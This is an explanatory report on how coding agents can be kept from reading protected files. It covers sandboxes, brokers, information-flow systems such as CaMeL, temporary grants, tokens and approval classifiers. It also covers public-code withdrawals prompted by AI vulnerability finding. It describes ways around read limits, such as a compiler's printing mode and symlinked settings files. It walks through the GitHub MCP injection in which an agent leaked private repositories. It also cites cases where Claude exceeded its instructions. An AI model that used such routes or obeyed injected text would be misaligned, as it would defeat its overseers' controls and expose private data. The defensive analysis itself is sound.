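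- **Account rules.** The compiler runs under the same account as the agent that started it. If that account can't open the library, the build fails.
- **Path rules.** Both reads open the same file at the same path.
- **Command rules.** The harness can permit the compiler by name, but many compilers can also print a source file instead of compiling it. The agent writes the command, so it chooses which of these happens.

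A sandbox is normally stronger because it passes its limits on to every program the agent starts, but this means the compiler also inherits a ban on reading code that was meant only for the agent. Type enforcement can give the compiler its own label, but an administrator has to load the policy, and the agent can still read whatever the compiler prints. Zheng and colleagues' kernel-level system, ActPlane, has the same problem. Roy points out that its rule would have to exempt the compiler, and the agent could then use that exemption itself.

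### Fifteen read routes

Roy listed fifteen types of route by which a protected file could reach the agent's context and worked out which ones Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox covered in that project.

| What covers the route | Number of routes | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and sandbox | 2 | familiar commands that name the file |
| Sandbox alone | 7 | shell reads whose wording doesn't match any rule |
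| Rules alone | 1 | the harness's own file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | the compiler's printing mode, a build recipe, saved project history, an outside tool server, and a hook |

Two other mechanisms gave no protection. The container shared the whole project folder with the agent, including the protected files, and the instruction file stated the rule without enforcing it.

Most of this classification rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It has 60 entries, covering fifteen routes and four mechanisms. Roy read four entries directly from the rule set and took five from explicit statements in Anthropic's documentation. Another 21 follow from that documentation or from how command shells work. The remaining 30 are the entries for the container and the instruction file, which are all the same. Roy tested only two of the fifteen routes, both in July 2026 with decoy files, and saw refusals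 on both. Nobody else checked the classification. It is a useful description of one setup, but it can't show how often an attack would succeed.

The clinic could probably close three of the five gaps by keeping the library out of the project's saved history, checking what its hooks read, and running outside tool servers under an account that can't open the library. The compiler and build recipe gaps are harder to close because the build needs both. Roy considers the compiler gap the most important and has not closed it.

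### What a sufficient check would need

According to Roy, a check that enforced the rule would need four properties:

1. It runs when a program opens the file, since the text of a command may not show which files will be opened.
2. Its permission does not pass to other programs that the reader starts. Otherwise the compiler could become a confused deputy and lend its access to a program that has none.
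3. The program that starts the reader cannot satisfy the check on the reader's behalf. Otherwise the agent could get the exemption simply by starting the compiler.
4. It limits what the reader may hand back. If the agent can run the compiler and see everything it prints, the agent can read the library through it.

Roy found no existing system with the third property and offers no way to enforce the fourth. These conclusions apply to an ordinary user, who cannot change the harness or the kernel. An administrator can do more, though the fourth property would still be difficult to enforce, because it concerns the compiler's output rather than who opened the file.

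### Access by purpose

Computer security has a name for the clinic's rule: purpose-based access control, which decides each access by what it is for. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2008), developed a version for company databases. Each piece of data has intended purposes, and each request has an access purpose. The purposes form a tree, with general ones above specific ones, and the owner can both allow and prohibit them:

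permitted purposes = (allowed purposes and everything below them) − (prohibited purposes and everything above or below them)

Suppose the clinic's tree has "use" at the top, with "build" and "study" below it, and "debug" and "document" below "study". The clinic allows "use" of the library and prohibits "study". Allowing "use" permits all five purposes. Prohibiting "study" then removes "study", "debug", "document" and "use", because a general permission to use the library would include studying it. Only "build" is left, which is what the clinic wants.

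The system still has to learn the purpose of each request. Byun and Li consider three ways:

- The user states it, which "requires complete trust on the users".
- Someone registers each application with a fixed purpose, which doesn't work for complex applications that use data for several purposes.
- The system infers it from context, which is hard to do accurately and efficiently.

One approach lets users state a purpose, then checks it against their role and circumstances. For example, a company might accept the purpose "service update" only from marketing staff assigned to that job, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. The check works because employees can't assign themselves a role or change the company's clock.

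When an agent runs under the developer's account, the harness has nothing comparable to check. The agent writes the whole command, including every part that the permission rules inspect. Requiring it to write "build" beside each read would only add more text from the same source. Even an honest agent could mislabel a read because it misunderstood the task or followed a comment in a file telling it to describe all reads as builds.

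Newer proposals don't let the agent make the declaration. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session states the task and lists the permitted resources and actions. This list can only narrow the access the agent already has, and the agent cannot change it. The person also chooses whether to block actions outside the list or only record them. Recording does little to enforce a read limit, because the agent already has the contents by then. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate that narrows which tools the agent may use, but notes that the certificate doesn't prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose. The clinic has the same problem. Building the system is part of fixing the clock bug, so the agent may do it for a proper reason and still end up seeing the library's source.

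### The broker, step by step

A broker is a separate trusted program that uses the protected item on the agent's behalf. Roy describes one for builds, which needs no change to the harness or the kernel. At the clinic it would work like this:

1. The clinic moves the library to a second account, outside the files that the agent can reach.
2. A person writes the build recipe and stores it where the agent can't edit it.
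3. The agent edits the booking system, saves a version, and sends the broker a request that names that version and nothing else. It can't add compiler options.
4. The broker builds that version with the library and runs the tests.
5. The broker filters the output and returns what is left.
6. The agent reads the reply, changes its code and sends another request.

The reply can still reveal parts of the library. A compiler's error message often quotes the line it rejects, and some compiler output contains a whole source file. The library's protection therefore depends mostly on the broker's filter, and each time the clinic loosens the filter, more of the library can get through. Step 4 is also a risk because the agent may have written some of the tests, and a test that runs under the second account could open the library and print it. It would be safer to run the tests under a third account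 that gets only the compiled program.

The compiled program contains some protected content, such as numerical constants and the names of routines. The broker can remove the names and other debugging information, but a determined reader might still reconstruct part of how the library works. Any customer who receives a compiled program can try this, so the supplier's license may already address such attempts.

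The agent also learns less from a failed build. If the broker returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent has to guess what went wrong, but if it returns the full error message, the agent may see the line of restricted code that caused the failure. And someone at the clinic has to maintain the build recipe, which developers now often leave to the agent.

Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent is editing. The clinic's library fits well. It comes from a supplier and presumably changes only a few times a year, and most errors during the clock repair will be in the clinic's own code, which the broker can quote freely. Roy's protected models fit less well if the researchers are still developing them, because the agent then needs to see the errors in those models.

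Brokers can also protect passwords. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called SUDP in which a custodian holds the user's credentials. The user approves a standard description of one operation, and the custodian checks the approval before carrying out that operation. With a similar system, a clinic's agent could request a particular database query without seeing the production passwords. Passwords are easier to protect than the library because the result of a query does not need to contain them.

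### A local model that asks for advice

The license forbids sending the library to a third party, so another option is to run a model on the clinic's own computers. Models small enough to run there are usually weaker. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a small local model reads and edits the code, and asks a stronger hosted model for advice when it needs help. The hosted model receives only the questions.

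Before training, the local model put an average of 4.42 private names or file paths into each question. Jiang and colleagues had another model rewrite these questions to describe things by role, for example "a cache key that belongs to one user" instead of the key's real name. They kept a rewrite only if it revealed fewer private names and the repair still succeeded when they replayed it with the new question. They then trained the local model on the rewrites and on its own successful repairs.

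On 500 real software issues, the trained model revealed 1.20 private names per question. It copied less code too, though the drop was smaller, from 8.4 to 5.9 five-token sequences per question (a token is a word or part of one). It solved 37.6% of the issues, up from 24.6%. Most of that improvement came from the training rather than the advice, because the trained model solved 36.2% with no adviser. With a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.8, it solved 40.6%.

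Telling the untrained model to protect private code made it ask for help less often, but each question revealed as much as before. Someone measuring only total leakage would have mistaken this for better privacy. The study counts only literal copying, so it would miss a question that avoids every name in the library but still explains its design to the provider.

### How much a reply can give away

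The strictest standard for a broker is noninterference, which means that nothing the agent sees depends on the protected file. For any two versions of the library, L₁ and L₂, and any series of requests *r*, the agent's view must satisfy

view(L₁, *r*) = view(L₂, *r*).

No useful build broker can meet this standard. If one version of the library has a bug that makes a test fail, the agent learns something about the library even from a bare "fail". Roy's rule instead allows only compiler messages and the compiled program to be disclosed.

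Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also think noninterference is too strict for agents, because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. They designed their system, FIDES, to provide a weaker property, explicit secrecy. It stops the agent from copying secret data to a public place, but an observer may still learn something about the data from the agent's choice of actions.

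The size of each reply limits how much it can reveal about the hidden code. A reply chosen from *n* fixed messages reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, so "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit. A thousand builds would then reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far less than a library of several hundred files contains. If each reply could quote one 80-character line, the same thousand builds could reveal 80,000 characters. FIDES applies this idea by labelling each value as a yes-or-no answer, a choice from a list or free text, so the owner can release small values and keep free text hidden.

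Short secrets need more care. A random 16-character password contains only about 105 bits, so a little over a hundred well-chosen yes-or-no answers could in principle reveal all of it. The clinic should limit how many times an agent can ask a broker about a password, even if each answer seems harmless.

### Tracking data after the read

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate, because access control only allows or denies each request. Information-flow control covers what happens to the data after access is granted. Like ActPlane, it attaches labels that follow the data and checks them before anything leaves.

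A label can list who may read an item. When a program combines two items, only those on both lists may read the result. Suppose the developer and the supplier may read the library, while the developer and the model's provider may read the clinic's source code. Only the developer may read a file that mixes the two, so the system would not send it to the provider. Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source.

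The best-known system of this kind for agents is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose the developer asks it to email the supplier last night's error from the text-message library:

1. A planning model sees the developer's request but not the error log. It writes a short program that reads the log, extracts the error and sends it to the supplier.
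2. CaMeL's interpreter runs that program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the log and returns the error message. The interpreter stores the message as a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy written as ordinary code checks those records. If the log contains patient names that the supplier may not see, the policy blocks the email.

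The planning model handles the log without reading it. Hostile text in the log could make the second model return a false error message, but could not add a step to the plan. FIDES works similarly, but it hides a result from its planner only when the result has a more restrictive label than what the planner has already seen.

An agent could use this method to pass the library to the compiler without reading it. But the compiler's messages would carry the library's label, so they would also stay hidden until someone decided which parts to release. The broker's filter requires the same decision.

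CaMeL's second model does read the contents, so they leave the machine if an outside provider hosts that model. Costa and colleagues assume that adversaries can't see what FIDES sends to a model. FIDES doesn't normally check those messages, but they explain how to add a check. The clinic would need to add it and treat the model's provider as an outside recipient.

These designs also suit some jobs better than others. A bug fix is hard to plan in advance because what the agent finds in one file determines which file it opens next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the same limitation for tasks in which untrusted data specifies the steps. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES both depend on tools with clear meanings. A "send email" tool has a clear meaning, but a shell command can do almost anything.

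Labels also tend to accumulate. Nobody can yet trace which part of a model's input influenced which part of its output, so a careful system gives the output every label from the input. If the clinic's agent read one library file, everything it wrote later in that session would count as confidential.

### What has followed CaMeL

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program starts with the value "rich" set to yes and changes it to no only if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret when it changes. If the balance is high, the value never changes, so it stays public and reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover, and an attacker could use repeated failures to extract a secret one bit at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to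 several cooperating agents, inherits the gap in how CaMeL tracks values.

Garby and colleagues built a replacement and gave a computer-checked proof that it satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof covers the program that calls the model, so it applies to every agent that runs on that program. It does not rule out one kind of leak, in which a secret may still affect whether a program finishes. Owners can deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted, and the proof shows that doing so cannot expose secrets.

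They tested an agent built this way, called Randori, on 16 simulated banking tasks, with nine attacks on each and three repetitions. These are the results with GPT-5.2, counting only the runs that finished:

| System | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL without its policy checks | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL with its policy checks | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |

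CaMeL's policy checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks. They stopped hardly any additional attacks, because separating the planner from untrusted text had already stopped almost all of them. The checks may still be useful to a clinic worried about its library, because it cares more about where data goes, whereas these attacks mostly tried to take over the agent. The difference between Randori and CaMeL without checks is well within the margin of error. None of the tasks involved reading source code.

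Simple labels can miss a secret's influence, because a model can paraphrase the secret, act on it or store it in memory for a later session without copying a word. The system in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) tracks these kinds of influence and detected far more of them than FIDES did in 400 test scenarios. It analyzes the agent's records after the agent has acted, so it could tell the clinic that the library had influenced a public bug report but could not have prevented that influence.

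CaMeLoT instead checks CaMeL's plan before any of it runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, then tests the map against rules such as "never send a message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planning model, which can try again. Checking in advance is especially useful for reads, because the system can reject a plan to open the library and contact an outside server before anything reads the library. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that their simplified treatment of loops will block some safe plans.

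## Temporary grants, scoped tokens and human approval

An agent often needs a file for only a few minutes of a long task. The clinic's agent might have to open the calendar code once to rule it out as the cause of the clock bug. A fixed allowlist either blocks that file or leaves it readable until the task ends. A temporary grant makes it readable for just one step. Often, a person decides when to allow this by answering a prompt.

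### A grant that ends before the task does

*Lingering Authority* takes its title from permission that outlasts the step that justified it. It presents PORTICO (June 2026), a program that sits between the model and its tools and checks each tool call against a task contract. Someone writes the contract before the task starts. In the example where an agent carries a timeout setting from one file into another, the contract contains:

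- the first set of permissions, which lets the agent read and change `src/api.py` and its test, and run that test;
- an optional extra, which lets it read and change `src/serialization.py` and read that file's test, if it asks;
- the events that end the extra, such as the tests passing;
- permanent bans on reading `notes/packaging.md`, changing the list of required packages and using the network.

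The task then goes as follows:

| Step | What the agent does | How PORTICO responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts work | Offers only the first set of permissions |
| 2 | Tries to read the packaging note | Refuses |
| 3 | Requests `src/serialization.py` | Finds the matching extra in the contract and issues a grant, without opening the file yet |
| 4 | Reads and edits the file | Permits both under the grant |
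| 5 | Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant |
| 6 | Tries to use the old grant again | Refuses |
| 7 | Tries the packaging note again | Refuses |

The grant in step 3 gives the agent handles, which work like the capability tickets Hardy proposed for the compiler. Each handle covers one file and one kind of use, and PORTICO checks it against its own records every time the agent uses it. After step 5, the agent still has the file's name but no valid handle for it.

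The model's request can only select extra access that the contract already contains, and PORTICO ignores any statement from the model that it has finished a step. The test result counts because PORTICO launched the tests itself. Reopening a closed grant requires a new event from outside the model, such as a person's approval.

### What the PORTICO tests measured

The main comparison was with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both systems completed the task in all ten runs. After closure, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to read the file again, and the other system permitted all ten. This confirms that the mechanism works, but the result was largely expected because the other system had no means of refusing. In six more cases, a model received a hostile instruction to reuse an expired permission to change a file, alter Git's records or contact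 a server. PORTICO stopped all six, and the other system stopped none.

In tasks designed to tempt the agent, it did something forbidden in every run with full access, in 82% of runs with a fixed allowlist, and in none with PORTICO. PORTICO's score was almost guaranteed to be near zero, because the same contract determined both what it blocked and what counted as forbidden. PORTICO also hides unavailable files from the model's list of options, but it is unclear whether this helps. Hiding them reduced the number of blocked requests from 84 to 67 in one set of tasks and raised it from 39 to 48 in another.

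PORTICO's restrictions reduced how many tasks agents finished. On 37 coding tasks, agents limited to the first set of permissions succeeded in 21% of runs. Temporary grants raised that to 87%, compared with 97% under a fixed allowlist or an ordinary sandbox. Some runs failed because the grant was too narrow, and others because the contract included no extra permission that the agent could request. In supplementary tests on real projects, agents completed all 42 tasks under the system without revocation but only 31 under PORTICO, partly because PORTICO closed some grants too early. The main tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed all three of the tasks they tried under PORTICO, so the restrictions may hinder stronger models less, but three tasks are too few to tell.

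PORTICO's guarantees depend on every tool call passing through it and on its catalog correctly identifying the files and effects each call involves. A test can open files that its command never names, so PORTICO still needs a sandbox underneath. The contract also has to be right. When the researchers deliberately wrote one that allowed the packaging note, PORTICO let the agent read the note. They did not measure how long contracts take to write. For the clock bug, somebody at the clinic would have to guess beforehand that the agent might want the calendar code.

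### What revocation cannot take back

*Lingering Authority* states that revocation does not change "model memory". In the ten-run comparison, PORTICO blocked the agent from rereading the file. This did very little to limit what the agent could read, because the contents were still in its context and, with a hosted model, had already been sent to the provider.

Closing a grant does protect a file the agent never opened. It also protects later versions of a file, which matters for a log or for passwords the clinic has since changed. Closing a grant is more useful against unwanted changes, since an agent that remembers a file still needs permission to alter it.

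An agent that loses a grant still has what it read in its context until that context is discarded, so revoking the grant should not be treated as removing the contents. Parkinson and colleagues apply this rule in their elastic scheme, which lets an agent draw on a budget for extra access up to a ceiling. The ceiling counts every kind of access the agent has held since its session began, including access it has given up. An agent that has seen private data and text from strangers therefore can't obtain a way to send data out, even if it no longer has access to either. It can't reset the count by asking for a new session, and any helper agents inherit the count. The researchers admit that the scheme loses track of data once the agent passes it to an unrelated program.

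At the clinic, the developer could give the calendar check to a separate agent, get a one-line answer back and end that session. The main agent would never receive the calendar code, though the provider might still keep its copy of the code.

### Tokens for code on a remote service

If the clinic also stores its code on GitHub, the agent can read it there, where the laptop's file permissions don't apply. GitHub instead checks a token, a long password that a program presents with each request. A token can grant all or part of its owner's access, but never more.

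GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds of token. A classic token reaches every repository in the user's personal account and in any organization the user can access. A fine-grained token covers all of one owner's repositories or only those the user selects. It also sets a separate level of access, such as read or write, for each kind of item, and it can expire. If a link pre-fills the token form, the expiry period defaults to 30 days unless the link specifies another. For the clock bug, the developer could create a token that reads only the booking repository and expires the next day.

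Such a token still limits reading only coarsely, because it can't exclude a single folder, such as the one holding the hidden acceptance tests. Write access always includes read access, so an agent allowed to upload its repair can also read all the code in that repository. An expiry date set days ahead does little to protect the code, because an agent can copy it in seconds. Every token can also read all public repositories on GitHub, so no token keeps the agent away from text written by strangers.

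A single fine-grained token also can't cover two organizations, and a user can't use one to contribute to a public project they don't belong to. Developers who need to do either have a reason to go back to a classic token, which gives much wider access.

### The GitHub MCP case

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed what can happen when one connection reaches too many repositories. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools, and GitHub's official server for it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack:

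1. A user has a public repository, which holds a simple Pacman game, and several private ones.
2. An attacker posts an issue containing hidden instructions in the public repository, as anyone may.
3. The user asks the agent, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues there.
4. The agent reads the malicious issue and follows it into the private repositories.
5. It publishes what it found in a proposed change to the Pacman game, where anyone can read it.

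The leaked material included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs invented the user and the repositories for the demonstration, so nobody was harmed. The server's code had no flaws. The agent used its tools as intended, on an account that could open both kinds of repository, and Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub could not fix the problem alone.

Parkinson and colleagues point out that a fine-grained token that only allowed reading the public repository would have prevented the attack. But they add that the user's next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that might involve another repository. A person who has to create a new token each time will probably make one broad token and keep it. In their scheme, a separate program instead issues a short-lived token for each added permission.

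Invariant Labs proposes a simpler rule, that an agent may use only one repository per session, and sells software to enforce it. Under this rule, the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the public issues. The rule suits the clock bug well, but it would hinder a change that involves two repositories, because the developer would have to start a new session with an empty context for each one.

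GitHub (2025) later began scanning MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and similar secrets. That should catch many leaked keys, but a credential scanner isn't designed to stop a salary or a page of the clinic's source code.

### How carefully people approve requests

By default, Claude Desktop, the program in the MCP demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. This is one result of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them.

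Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. They were most careful about letting agents read secrets and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without close review. The share was highest, at 36%, for using the internet or connected outside tools.

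Most people who check an agent's code carefully don't check its actions as carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent changed, less often approved reads of secrets without review. Diffs don't show what an agent read, so inspecting them may simply be a sign of a careful person.

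Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Discouragingly for a clinic, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical or medical harm also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully.

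These answers describe what people remember doing, and the respondents were not a representative sample. Wu and colleagues removed about two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because they were completed implausibly fast. A quick approval can also be sensible when the request is familiar. Still, only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of their agents' actions, so most would have trouble determining later which files an agent had read.

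### A prompt that names the wrong file

Even a careful person can approve the wrong thing if the approval prompt is misleading. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes this problem in six coding tools: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. A malicious project contains what looks like an ordinary settings file but is a symbolic link to a file outside the project. The agent follows the link, but in several tools the approval prompt showed only the harmless name.

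In Claude Code, the agent's written reasoning identified the real target, but the tool asked the user to approve an edit to `project_settings.json`. Two of the tools made the change first and then offered to undo it.

Most of Wiz's tests involved changing files, but one involved reading a file. Wiz created a link in a project to a file of fake cloud credentials outside it, then asked Augment about keys in the project. Augment followed the link, read the file and displayed its contents in the chat without showing an approval prompt.

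Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. As of July 8, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports without announcing a fix. Anthropic rejected Wiz's report, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the project folder and then approved the prompt. Wiz replies that consent means little if the prompt names a different file from the one the agent will act on. That seems right, particularly since the software could find the true target and the user had no practical way to. Current versions of Claude Code warn about such links, and Anthropic told Wiz that it added the warning shortly before receiving the report.

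The harness can fix this by working out where a link leads before it asks for approval, showing the user that location, and warning them if it is outside the project. This makes the prompt accurate, but the user still has to read it.

### Letting a classifier decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewing agent replaces the person who would review Codex's requests to cross its sandbox boundary, and the sandbox's limits stay the same.

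Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. A separate check scans the text the agent reads and adds a warning if it looks like a prompt injection. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

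Anthropic has published several error rates. The August figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Test | Published | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | March | harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | March | dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | March | dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |
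| 1,053 dangerous commands from a study of human testers | August | dangerous action allowed | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | August | dangerous action allowed | 7% |

The 17% is the most realistic of the figures for dangerous actions because it comes from actions Claude really attempted. It is also the least precise, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

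The study of human testers gives the most direct comparison with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professionals work through coding sessions and, partway through each one, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier missed only six commands that a person caught. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, so adding human review would hardly have helped.

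The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live patient database, since they were working on somebody else's code in a test environment. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support its own product. But its usage data supports the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, yet they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most single commands are probably harmless, which explains part of the gap. People probably also think harder about one plan than about their fortieth command. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backward for people who carefully check every action, but such people appear to be rare.

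For a read limit, the bigger problem is that neither the person nor the classifier checks most reads. According to Anthropic's March account, the agent's file-reading and search tools skip the classifier because they can't change anything. Manual mode doesn't ask about ordinary reads either. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists reading `.env` files as an action auto mode allows by default. The classifier does review shell commands, and it should block one that prints a working password into the transcript or opens a location the user listed as sensitive. But it mainly tries to stop data from being sent to the wrong place, which is too late for a read limit if the model is hosted.

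In auto mode, the first time the agent's file tools try to open something outside the project, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads. If the user chooses to block them, Claude Code turns on `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` for every later session. This is much better than prompting for each file, because the user can consider the question once and set a lasting rule. Background sessions skip the question and allow the reads.

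A developer can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't touch the production database", and the classifier will block actions that conflict with it. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the limit, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session. Telling Claude Code not to open `passwords.env` is even less reliable, because the classifier apparently never checks reads made through the file-reading tool. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

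## Withholding published source code from AI

The controls described so far work only on an agent whose operator accepts them. If the clinic published its booking system's source code, anyone could download it and give it to their own model, regardless of the rules set on the clinic's laptop. Source code can reveal a program's weak points to an attacker, and some owners have taken their code offline because AI is now so good at finding them.

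### Cal.com

Cal.com, which sells scheduling software, published its source code for five years, then made the code of its commercial product private in April 2026. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, by co-founder and chief executive Pumfleet, gives security as the only reason. Pumfleet argues that finding a flaw used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, and that people never had the patience to find everything. AI can now scan a whole codebase systematically, so publishing the code is like "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company also had no reliable way to tell whether its code was safe, because AI security products each reported different flaws.

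Cal.com had a recent reason to worry. According to the blog WhyOps, the security company Gecko Security used AI to find flaws in Cal.com's hosted service that let an attacker take over accounts completely, and published them in January.

Cal.com still publishes a version called Cal.diy under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. Pumfleet recommends it for hobbyists and says that the commercial code now differs substantially, with rewritten login and data-handling systems. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* says Cal.diy looks like "crippleware", but acknowledges not having tried it. Pumfleet calls closing the source an imperfect solution and hopes to reopen it one day.

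### NHS England

NHS England, which runs England's health service, went further and told staff on April 29 that all its code repositories had to be private by default from May 11, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Its Engineering Board could approve exceptions. The guidance named Mythos, an Anthropic model with a strong record of finding flaws, which only selected organizations could use at the time. NHS England called the restriction temporary. Saif Abed, a security adviser, thought that was sensible, but expected a published threat assessment and a funded plan to follow.

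Researchers with access to Mythos had told NHS England about severe flaws in commonly used software, according to a report from the health magazine HSJ on pslhub. One of the researchers said restricting access to the code "will not improve security". If the flaws were in software that many organizations use, hiding NHS England's own code would do little about them.

The government's digital service and its science department responded on May 14 with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which advises public bodies to keep publishing code by default. It says that a team that wants to close some code should write a short threat model identifying the attacker, what publication would add and how harm could realistically follow, and that exceptions should be narrow and expire.

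NHS England has continued to withdraw code regardless. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reports that four NHS-related organizations withdrew about a third of their repositories between May and late November, at least 152 of them since the start of September. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) explains that NHS England has considerable independence from the central government's digital rules, and that those rules are enforced unevenly.

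Other public bodies are still publishing their source code. In September, the housing ministry released the code for its system for managing data on homes for Ukrainian refugees (Stevens, 2026, *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*).

### What closing the source can hide

Closing a repository doesn't remove the copies that other people already have. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS's digital unit, objected to the closures in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026), on the blog shkspr.mobi, and helped back up every NHS repository. The licenses allow anyone to republish the code. Eden also suspects that Mythos has retained the code from its training. Models don't usually retain all their training data line by line, but an attacker can use a downloaded copy instead.

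After a few years of rewriting, copies of Cal.com's old source might reveal fairly little about its current service. Closing the source protects new code much better than code already published, so it protects very little at first.

An attacker can also study the finished program without its source. FOSS Force describes a model that was given machine code printed in 1986 for the Apple IIe, a home computer. The model worked out what the program did, labeled its parts and found a subtle bug. That program was tiny, so the example doesn't show that a model could do the same with a large one. The objection also applies mainly to software that people install. Cal.com runs its commercial product on its own servers, so a customer's browser receives only part of the program.

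But an attacker can still probe a hosted service, and AI makes this faster too. Gecko Security found the flaws in Cal.com's running service, but Cal.com's source was still public then, so the case doesn't show that probing alone would have been enough to find them.

The dispute is mostly about how much the source adds to these other methods. According to the government guidance, published source code gives attackers a modest advantage that may grow with AI, but slow patching matters more. The guidance cites user research for this but gives no measurements. A good test would have the same model attack the same service with and without the source, then compare what it found and how long it took.

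Closing the source may also hide fixes from attackers. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. In an open project, the fix is one of those clues, and an attacker can study it before users have installed it. Cal.com can fix its own servers without showing anyone what changed.

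These arguments support closing some code, but they only weakly support NHS England's policy. Eden says that most of NHS England's repositories hold data sets, guidance, research tools and similar material that could not realistically cause a security incident. Näder says that the withdrawn repositories include interoperability standards and code for producing health statistics. An attacker would seem to gain little from these.

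### What defenders lose

Cal.com can still scan its private code with AI, the most important tool for finding problems, but it loses the help of people outside the company. Johannes Näder made this point about NHS England in FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), arguing that closing repositories "only limits who can help find and fix problems".

Free help for open-source projects is becoming more valuable. In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which regularly checks these projects for vulnerabilities using Anthropic's strongest models, at no charge (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). A company with closed code presumably has to pay for its own scans.

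One recent case supports both sides. ControlPlane, a security company, used Claude Opus and Sonnet to examine 349 public codebases from 33 UK public bodies and found problems such as leaked credentials in two-thirds of them. *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working Microsoft credential on GitHub for 18 months. The credential gave access to all the SharePoint document sites in the Inspectorate's system.

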